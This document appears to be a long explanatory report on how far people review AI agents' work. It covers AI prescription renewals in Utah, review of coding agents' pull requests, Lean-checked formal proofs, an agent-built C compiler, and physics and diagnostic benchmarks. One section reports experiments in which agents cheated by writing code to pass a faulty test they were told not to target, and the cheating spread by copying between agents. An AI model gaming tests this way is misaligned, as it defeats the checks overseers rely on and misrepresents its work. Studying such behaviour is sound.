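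Physicians may also miss an error because they and the AI lack the same information. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require Doctronic to see patients' existing health records. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem and nobody has the record, the AI and the physician will probably agree on the wrong renewal. Incentives could also lead physicians to miss errors. Fadul advises Nolla and is also one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. The state plans to have outside auditors and academic groups check the decision logs, which should help if they can see the original patient data and not only the AI's summary of it.

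Utah could estimate how many errors reviewers miss by comparing the findings of the two physicians who must approve each prescription, provided that they work separately. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and catching again. If one physician finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8·6/4 = 12. Together they found ten, so both missed about two. The true number missed is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one physician to find are often hard for the other. The estimate would still be more useful than an agreement rate, and the state could collect it before physicians start reviewing only a sample.

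## Coding agents and the move to pull-request review

Utah plans to reduce in stages how much of an AI's work a physician reads. Software teams have moved in a similar direction without a regulator. In 2023, a developer typically approved AI-written code a few lines at a time. By late 2026, many developers first saw the code as a finished pull request, and some teams merged it without anyone reading it.

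### From single suggestions to whole changes

In 2023 GitHub Copilot worked mainly as autocomplete, proposing the next few lines as the developer typed. The developer pressed a key to accept them. In 2024 editors such as Cursor began to offer agents that could change several files in response to one request, and Copilot gained an agent mode in February 2025. Developers using these agents accepted or rejected whole sets of edits, and approved terminal commands through prompts like those in Claude Code.

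In May 2025, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the public version of Google's Jules came out within a week of each other, and Cursor added background agents at about the same time. These agents work on a remote machine while the user does something else, and their output can go straight into a pull request. Copilot's agent opens a draft pull request when it starts work, whereas Codex first shows its result to the user, who decides whether to open one. Jules presents a plan before it writes code. GitHub requires a person to approve the project's automatic workflows before they run on the Copilot agent's code, and where a project requires an approving review, the person who requested the change can't provide it.

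By August 2026, according to Anthropic, some of its customers rarely saw the steps between assigning a task and reviewing the result. The self-driving company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning. People still make many decisions before the code is written. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. The sample includes only interactive sessions, so people probably make an even smaller share of the decisions when agents run unattended.

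### How much there is to review

Developers report that it has become harder to keep up with review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, 76% of developers said they can't verify AI code fast enough. Sonar, like CodeRabbit, sells code checking.

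Repository data are less commercial but older. Most of the studies use AIDev, a public collection of nearly a million pull requests by five coding agents. They usually analyze a subset of 33,596 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars. Codex wrote 65% of that subset, so averages across all agents mostly describe Codex.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2026) followed projects for longer. They sampled 2,860 repositories that contained both agent and human pull requests and collected their history up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20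 minutes to two or three hours, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight.

These figures don't suggest that teams steadily stopped reviewing as agents improved. But who counts as a reviewer makes a big difference. Agarwal and colleagues also averaged across projects over the whole period, which gives each project equal weight:

| People in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
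|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who invoked the agent counts as the author, someone other than the author looked at 25% of agent pull requests and 48% of human ones. If the agent counts as the author, the person who invoked it is an independent reviewer, and the share for agent pull requests rises to about 66%. The second view has some merit for catching bugs, because the person who invoked the agent didn't write the code. But they wrote the request, and may not notice that it was wrong.

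Individual reviewers may be looking less closely even as projects review more. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most reviews only left a comment, without approving or requesting changes. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% over a reviewer's successive reviews. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests piled up and not because people read for longer.

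Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals and drop in comments better than justified trust does, since justified trust should raise approvals without reducing inspection. But comments record only the problems a reviewer reports, so they don't measure how carefully the reviewer looks. Better code could also produce the same pattern. Three of their checks weigh against the better-code explanation without ruling it out: the change tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, the typical pull request didn't get smaller, and approval of human pull requests fell over the same months. Experienced users may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The study did not measure the quality of the approved code.

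### Merge rates and later repairs

According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 agent pull requests, or 51% when Codex is excluded. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) counted only closed pull requests and found a smaller gap between agents (76.8% merged) and humans (82.8%). Part of the difference between agents may come from the products' design. A Codex user can discard a poor result before it becomes a pull request, while Copilot's failures are public from the start.

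A rejection doesn't always mean that the agent failed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear agent failures. Some of the others duplicated work in another pull request. If that share holds for the rejected pull requests among the 33,596, about 10% of the total were clear failures. That rate is far too high for review to be pure overhead, unless automatic tests can find the same failures.

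Repository studies measure errors that got past review in two main ways. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts, in which developers undo a change, within 90 days of a merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that fixed the merged one within 30 days. They found candidates by date, type and shared files, then had an AI model, which they had checked against human annotators, decide which were direct fixes. Both studies draw on AIDev:

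| Author | Median lines changed | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Fixed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Humans | 52 | 76% | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex has the fewest reverts and the most fixes, so the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about which agent needs the closest review. Kraishan identified reverts by searching commit messages for the file that each pull request had changed most, a method that can count a revert of someone else's change to the same file. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) did not use reverts as a main outcome because developers also undo changes when they redesign something. The fix rates omit problems that nobody noticed within a month, and the rate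 for Claude Code is based on only 63 pull requests.

The comparison of fixes is more careful. Over the same period, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones needed a fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39. Agents wrote 69.6% of the fixes to their own work, and people wrote 27.4%. These figures don't show who noticed the problems, which is often harder than fixing them. All of this code dates from before August 2025, and the agents of late 2026 may well do better.

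Surveys by DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, point to problems for whole teams. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. Harvey (2025) writes in DORA's summary, *DORA 2025*, that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to teams producing more changes without strong automated testing and fast feedback. According to InfoQ (2026), DORA's 2026 report on the return from AI links AI adoption to better code quality but less stable delivery, and suggests that faster output can overwhelm manual review. These findings are associations in survey data, but they fit a simple explanation in which each change is no worse than before and teams now produce more changes than they can absorb.

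### What maintainers rejected after the tests passed

A team can rely on automated tests instead of human review only if the tests measure what reviewers care about. METR (2026) examined this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to score agents' code for real issues in open-source projects. METR asked four active maintainers of three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 agent-written pull requests for 95 issues. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the tests. The code came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them who had written what.

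The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes but only a third to a half of the agent changes that had passed the tests. METR divides the agents' acceptance rate by 68% to allow for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, and concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the agent changes that pass the tests.

Maintainers rejected changes for one of three main reasons: the change didn't fix the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or it was poorly written or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but more of its changes failed at their basic purpose. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality. Rejecting code for its style prevents a smaller and slower loss than catching a bug, so rejection rates alone overstate the value of review.

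The maintainers also asked for changes to 32% of the human-written code that their projects had previously accepted. In the formula for a checkpoint's value, this is a false-alarm rate of up to 32%, although standards may have changed since the code was merged. A false alarm about an agent's code usually leads to another round of edits, which takes the agent little effort, and another human review, which takes considerable time.

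The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after review, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of writing mergeable code. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The human changes averaged only 17 lines. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests may also err in the other direction by rejecting valid solutions, though METR found this for just one of 27 issues it checked.

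It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Maintainer acceptance rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the best model at each date. Newer agents may follow project standards much better. A team that wants to stop reading code would have to repeat the comparison with its own agent, tests and reviewers.

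### AI reviewers and smaller changes

Many teams have responded by having AI review the code first. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. An AI reviewer answers within minutes and doesn't tire, and the experiment with Claude Code's permission prompts showed that an automatic check can catch far more than an inattentive person. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that "review is the only gate left" because code is now so easy to produce that the effort of writing it no longer limits what gets built.

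But code review requires more than spotting a dangerous command. If the agent misunderstood the request, another copy of the same model may misunderstand it the same way. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites a study in which AI review comments on human code led to changes less often than human comments did. Farrag's own study looked at the knowledge of the rest of the project that human reviewers contribute. In one example, an agent had documented a function, and the reviewer pointed to a better one in a file the agent hadn't touched.

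In 6.5% of 92,042 human comments on agent pull requests, the reviewer named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the software used to find such references missed many. The odds that a comment included one rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files. An AI reviewer could supply some of this knowledge if it searched the whole project. Reviewers made similar comments on human pull requests, so the need for this knowledge isn't specific to agents' work. AI reviews also don't necessarily replace human ones. In Kraishan's data, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 4.0 reviews from bots and 3.6 from people.

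Teams can also ask agents for smaller changes. Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines and waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. But large and troublesome tasks produce more commits, so splitting them up may not remove the errors. Each extra pull request also takes some time to check, however small it is, and a reviewer who sees ten small changes separately may never question their overall design.

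### Review by risk, and merging unread code

Reviewing by risk means that people read changes to security or payment code, while routine changes go through after automatic checks. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads, in which practitioners recommended this policy among others. They argued that rules aimed at important changes shorten the wait for everything else, while rules that cover every change lengthen it. These are opinions, not measured effects. Only 14% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. Some companies have instead added sign-offs after outages.

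Teams seem to choose which kinds of agent pull requests to leave unreviewed. Among projects that sometimes merged without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' pull requests for tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of those that reorganized existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For human pull requests, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. A team that stops reading other code depends on its tests to catch mistakes, so a bad test can let through many bad changes. Tests that an agent both writes and has to pass therefore deserve more scrutiny than they seem to get, even though they may look safe to skip because they don't run in the finished product.

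The strongest argument for merging unread code is the arithmetic from the first section. Suppose a review takes ten minutes, costs $15, and finds half of all faults. If 4% of changes contain a fault, close to the rate of later fixes, review pays for itself only when the average fault costs more than $750. If 10% do, the threshold is $300. A misworded help page costs much less than either amount, and a bug in a billing system can cost far more. The 4% figure is probably too low for unread code, because people had reviewed many of those pull requests before merging and the study counted only faults that someone fixed within a month.

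There is little evidence on whether review prevents faults in agents' code. The subset of AIDev that Kraishan used has review records for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's, yet Codex's had half as many reverts. This doesn't show that reading the code is useless, because Codex may have received easier tasks, its users may have read the code before opening a pull request, or nobody may have looked closely enough to find a reason to revert it. Farrag cites older research on human-written code that links low review coverage to more defects after release. A proper test would randomly assign an agent's low-risk changes to human review or direct merging and compare the faults that followed.

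Even such a test could miss a problem that develops more slowly. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample worried about "comprehension debt", where a team owns working code that nobody understands. Reading a sound change can teach the reviewer something that helps when a later change goes wrong. The formula for a checkpoint's value omits this benefit, which doesn't shrink as the agent's error rate falls.

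### Whether the checking moved or disappeared

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching each step, verification moves into permissions, logs, automatic checks and repairs. They audited 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of the agent's activity were clearly visible in 37, but checkpoint placement in only six, the checker's independence in four and error recovery in two. The audit covers what developers publish, so it can't show how much checking anyone does. It does suggest how the claim could fail, since a company can remove the person and keep a log without replacing that person's judgment.

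In coding, much of the checking has moved. People check less while the agent is writing code and more after it has finished, and the person who requested a change often does the checking that a colleague used to do. Some checking also happens after the merge. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted within 30 days arrived in the first week. By February 2026, the share of agent pull requests that nobody reviewed had fallen to the same level as for human pull requests, which is evidence against a general disappearance of review. The best evidence for such a disappearance is the decline in comments that Yu and colleagues found, because a recorded review may involve very little checking.

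It is harder to establish whether people now spend more or less total time on checking, because repository timestamps don't separate reading from waiting. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. Self-reported savings are unreliable, but these give no sign that checking no longer takes effort.

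The move to pull requests only partly supports the idea that checkpoints shift to fewer, higher-level decisions. Developers make far fewer decisions per line of code than in 2023. But someone reviewing a pull request still has to judge details, such as whether a function already exists elsewhere or whether a fix breaks another file. Problems with these details were among the objections that METR's maintainers and Farrag's reviewers raised.

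## Proofs and compilers built in runs of days or weeks

People still review details in pull requests because automated tests cover only some of what matters. In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof. In 2026, two companies relied on such a program while teams of agents wrote proofs far too long for anyone to read. A compiler that agents built earlier that year had only tests to check it. The work left for people differed sharply between these projects, but they also used different models, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

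### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. It treats each statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is therefore like checking that a program never puts text where a number belongs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where agents share Lean proofs. The platform accepts a proof only if its type matches the stated theorem exactly and it contains no gaps or new axioms.

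The kernel catches nearly all invalid steps, even when errors become rare, so a person who rereads the proof to look for invalid steps adds almost nothing.

The checker can have bugs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits (2026) showed a bogus proof that Lean marked as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The usual protection is a second checker. Anthropic also ran its own Fermat proof through nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's kernel, so both checkers would have had to miss an invalid step.

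### Two proofs in 11 and 24 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a Lean version to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote one in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives its length as 13 million lines. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, occasionally told the agents what to do first.

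Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of all the statements and their dependencies. An agent could prove a theorem using statements that nobody had proved yet, which let many agents work at once. But if one of those statements is false, every proof that uses it is valid but useless. Lean can't detect this error immediately, and the agents may find out only after failing to prove the false statement.

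Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. The log in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records several false statements they caught. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma because it had argued one case instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone wrote a proof that relied on the lemma. On day 9, agents corrected another false statement and finished that branch of the proof less than three hours later.

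Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, worked on a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different argument. Mathematicians had relied on this literature for decades, so on this task formalization by machine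 exposed errors that expert readers had missed.

### The human decision moves to the statement

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what people intended. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project on Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A two-line version of the theorem looks right but is false because it lets a, b and c be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

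A mistake that makes a formal statement false does little harm, because nobody can prove it. Making the statement too weak, for example by adding a condition that the real theorem doesn't have, is more dangerous. Agents may then prove it easily, and readers may take it for the real theorem. Chen and colleagues cite an automated audit that judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the intended claim. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, about 38 of those files didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said they did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, warns that people still need to check the statements.

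How much a person has to read depends on how many new definitions the statement needs. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a person has to read only one line, because Mathlib, Lean's main community library, already contains the definitions and experts have checked them. The statement of the classification needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. At 400 lines an hour, one reader would need about 14 hours for the definitions, but more than 50 working years for the whole proof.

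Buzzard considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the agents had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and they couldn't have proved it. But this argument doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list that wrongly included extra groups would still cover every real one.

Prove2Me makes this review a formal checkpoint. Before agents start, the person who proposes a project must confirm the goal, the definitions and the main intermediate results one by one. To help people who can't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original text translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original. This gives reviewers information that raw code wouldn't. But Claude Code's permission prompts also required a decision on every item, so that requirement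 alone doesn't ensure careful reading.

### A compiler with only tests to check it

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how each agent worked in an isolated container with permission prompts switched off and started a new task whenever it finished one. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

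Carlini spent most of the effort on tests and feedback, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic tests that prevented this. Because Linux is one huge program, all 16 agents hit the same bug when compiling it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the new one. If the result failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, and different agents could work on different files.

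The compiler had serious defects despite its 99% pass rate. Even with every optimization on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with every optimization off. It couldn't build some real projects, and its tools for assembling and linking programs were still buggy. For one phase of starting Linux on x86 processors, it had to call GCC because its own output was too large. Carlini rated the code well below an expert's. Tests of whether a program gives the right answer don't measure its speed or how easily someone can maintain it. Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used LLVM compiler system, also reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed, but thought design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over implementation.

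Carlini knew about these defects and tried hard to fix several, but the fixes often broke something else. Human review would not have helped much with these known defects. It could have helped with the defects nobody had looked for, but at 400 lines an hour, reading the compiler would take 250 hours. At $90 an hour, the review would cost $22,500, more than the agents did.

### What happens when agents keep extending their own code

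*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents cope with the consequences of their own earlier decisions. It has 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, an agent gets new requirements and has to extend the program it wrote before. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for five more languages, so an agent that built the first version around Python has a lot to rewrite. The agents never see the tests, so nothing warns them that an earlier feature is broken.

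Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* lists newer results. "Main features" in the table means that a program passed the tests of behavior the requirements spelled out or showed:

| Agent's model | Main features work | All new features work | Everything works, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 28% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72% | 28% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 32% | 16% |

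In about half of the stages where all the new features worked, an older feature didn't, either because the agent had just broken it or because it had never fully worked. The share of stages where everything worked barely changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. This standard is strict, since one failed edge case counts as a failure, but it is the relevant one for someone who wants to leave an agent alone through many rounds of changes.

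The code also got harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. This share rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of 473 human-run projects. The comparison is rough because the human projects were often mature, while the agents started from nothing. The average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, though later stages involve larger programs and may be harder. Instructions to avoid bloated code made the first versions cleaner, but the code still got worse at about the same rate.

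Code quality matters even when a checker guarantees correctness. In the Fermat proof, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicated declarations elsewhere word for word, and the agents restated one basic lemma in more than 300 files. When Anthropic moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

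### Why a late discovery can cost more

An unnoticed error becomes harder to fix as other work comes to depend on it. Prove2Me's graph of statements limits the damage because it shows which theorems depend on a false one. Most software has no such record. A wrong assumption in one file can affect code in many others that never refer to it directly.

Diagnosis also takes longer when there is more history to search, but how much longer depends on the checker. If a test can show whether any saved version of a program contains the fault, the developer can test the middle version, discard the half of the history that can't contain the change that caused the fault, and repeat. This finds the responsible session among 2,000 in about 11 tests, and doubling the history adds only one more. Without a reliable test, someone may have to read the sessions in order, which is twice as much work when the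 history is twice as long.

Agents can also copy errors from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, so agents that did this were cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

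When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. The initial rise therefore came from the wording of the task, which a person could have reviewed once for the whole team.

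Copying had a much larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting bad work may therefore come too late if other agents have already seen it, so it may be safer to check work before adding it to the shared record.

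Vaid designed the tasks to tempt agents to cheat, and honest mistakes may spread less easily than cheats. The agents in the Fermat project often corrected one another, and they gained nothing from a cheat that Lean rejected. But a team with faulty tests is more like Vaid's experiment than like the Fermat project. The square-root rule for spacing checks assumes that each extra hour of delay wastes the same amount of work. If an error spreads to more agents every hour, checks need to be closer together than the rule gives.

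### The old rule about late fixes

Software engineers have long taught that late fixes cost far more than early ones. The idea goes back largely to Barry Boehm, who collected cost data from large projects in the 1970s. In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as doing so during requirements and design. For small, non-critical systems, they put the ratio at about five to one.

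Menzies and colleagues tested the rule in 2016 with records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014. They compared how long developers took to fix problems soon after introducing them with how long they took in later phases. Later fixes did not take consistently or substantially longer. All the teams followed a disciplined process with frequent reviews and detailed logs, so they may have caught errors before much work depended on them. The study did not measure the harm to users from faults in released software.

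The two findings can both be right for the projects they describe. The effect of delay varies, since a self-contained bug may be as easy to fix after a year as after a day. Comparisons of early and late fixes can also mislead because hard errors tend to stay hidden longer. Two months after Wiles announced the first version of the Fermat proof, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. The repair took that long because it required a new idea, which Wiles would have needed even if the reviewer had asked on the first day.

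A factor of 100 is therefore a poor default for deciding how often to check an agent. A team could estimate its own factor by recording when each error occurred, when someone found it, and how much work the team had to redo.

### What cheap agent labour leaves

Each session of work on Carlini's compiler cost about $10, which pays for less than seven minutes of a person's time at $90 an hour. Once someone knows which session went wrong, rerunning it may cost less than reviewing it closely. This weakens the case for human checks whose main purpose is to save agents from redoing work. It may even be cheaper to discard a badly structured program and have agents write a new one.

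But the new version needs checking too. With Lean, this mostly takes machine time. A clean build of the Fermat proof takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores, and nobody has to read the 13 million lines. A rewritten compiler, though, can have new defects that the tests don't detect, and someone has to read the code again to find them. Cheap labour therefore saves much more when automated checks can catch the defects.

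Rework also takes time, and extra agents can't always shorten it. When all 16 of Carlini's agents were stuck on the same Linux bug, running 16 didn't help until he found a way to divide the problem. If people have already installed a faulty program or built on a wrong theorem, redoing the original doesn't fix their copies or their later work.

Redoing the work doesn't help if the mistake is in the goal, because agents given the same wrong formal statement or misleading instruction may repeat the error in every version. A reviewer's time is therefore better spent on the few lines that define the task than on the millions that follow from them.

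## Physics calculations and diagnoses where the agent beats its reviewer

Lean can check a proof without anyone reading it, but most work has no such checker. An expert has to judge it, and experts make mistakes. If an agent errs less often than its reviewer, many of their disagreements will come from the reviewer's mistakes, and giving the reviewer the last word can make the results worse.

### Physics answers that corrected the answer key

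*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, often by changing a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day, adapts a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. The answers were hard to guess and mostly numerical, so the grading rarely depended on opinion.

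With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the three weaker agents solved between 21 and 34. Paying an expert $90 an hour to check one of Astra's answers by redoing a day's calculation would cost about 300 times as much as the answer itself.

Astra's score was lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra was right in every case. If "several" means at least three, Astra was wrong in at most one in four mismatches. The one problem it failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No agent solved it, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the wording.

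A mismatch between Astra's answer and an expert's led to a second look, but a mistake they shared would have counted as correct. Shared mistakes are possible because some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. Each agent also ran only once per problem, and one failure in 50 is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.05% to 11%.

The problems called for known techniques rather than new ideas. Chandra and colleagues still want people to choose the questions. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are not good at switching to a simpler related problem when the first is too hard.

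### Diagnoses by an AI and by physicians working alone

Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, compared the AI with general physicians on simulated patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or the AI then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, this model makes up a realistic result. Another model grades the diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

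The *Science* version used 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% of the complex cases right. Physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

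Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the earlier version tested only 21 physicians and denied them textbooks and colleagues. The newer scores partly address this objection. With references, physicians scored 14 percentage points higher on complex cases but still trailed by 47. They still worked alone, though, and Microsoft didn't test the specialists or teams to whom hospitals normally send such cases.

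An artificial setting probably doesn't explain the whole result. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real cases from a Boston emergency department.

Microsoft compared the AI with physicians who worked separately, not with physicians who reviewed its answers. The scores therefore don't measure how often a physician would catch a wrong diagnosis or overrule a right one. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* also had its ten physicians work on the cases independently of its AI agent.

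The scores allow a rough estimate of how much a physician could add. If the AI and a physician with references make their mistakes on the complex cases independently, only the AI is right in 53% of cases and only the physician in 6%. Someone who could always tell which one to believe would raise accuracy from the AI's 83% to 89%. A physician who replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own after every disagreement would lower it to 36%.

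But reviewing a diagnosis is easier than producing one. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may recognize it once someone names it, or notice that it doesn't fit a test result. The 36% is therefore a poor estimate of how well physicians would review diagnoses. Their performance as reviewers depends on how often they object to wrong answers and how often they object to right ones.

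### The arithmetic of overruling

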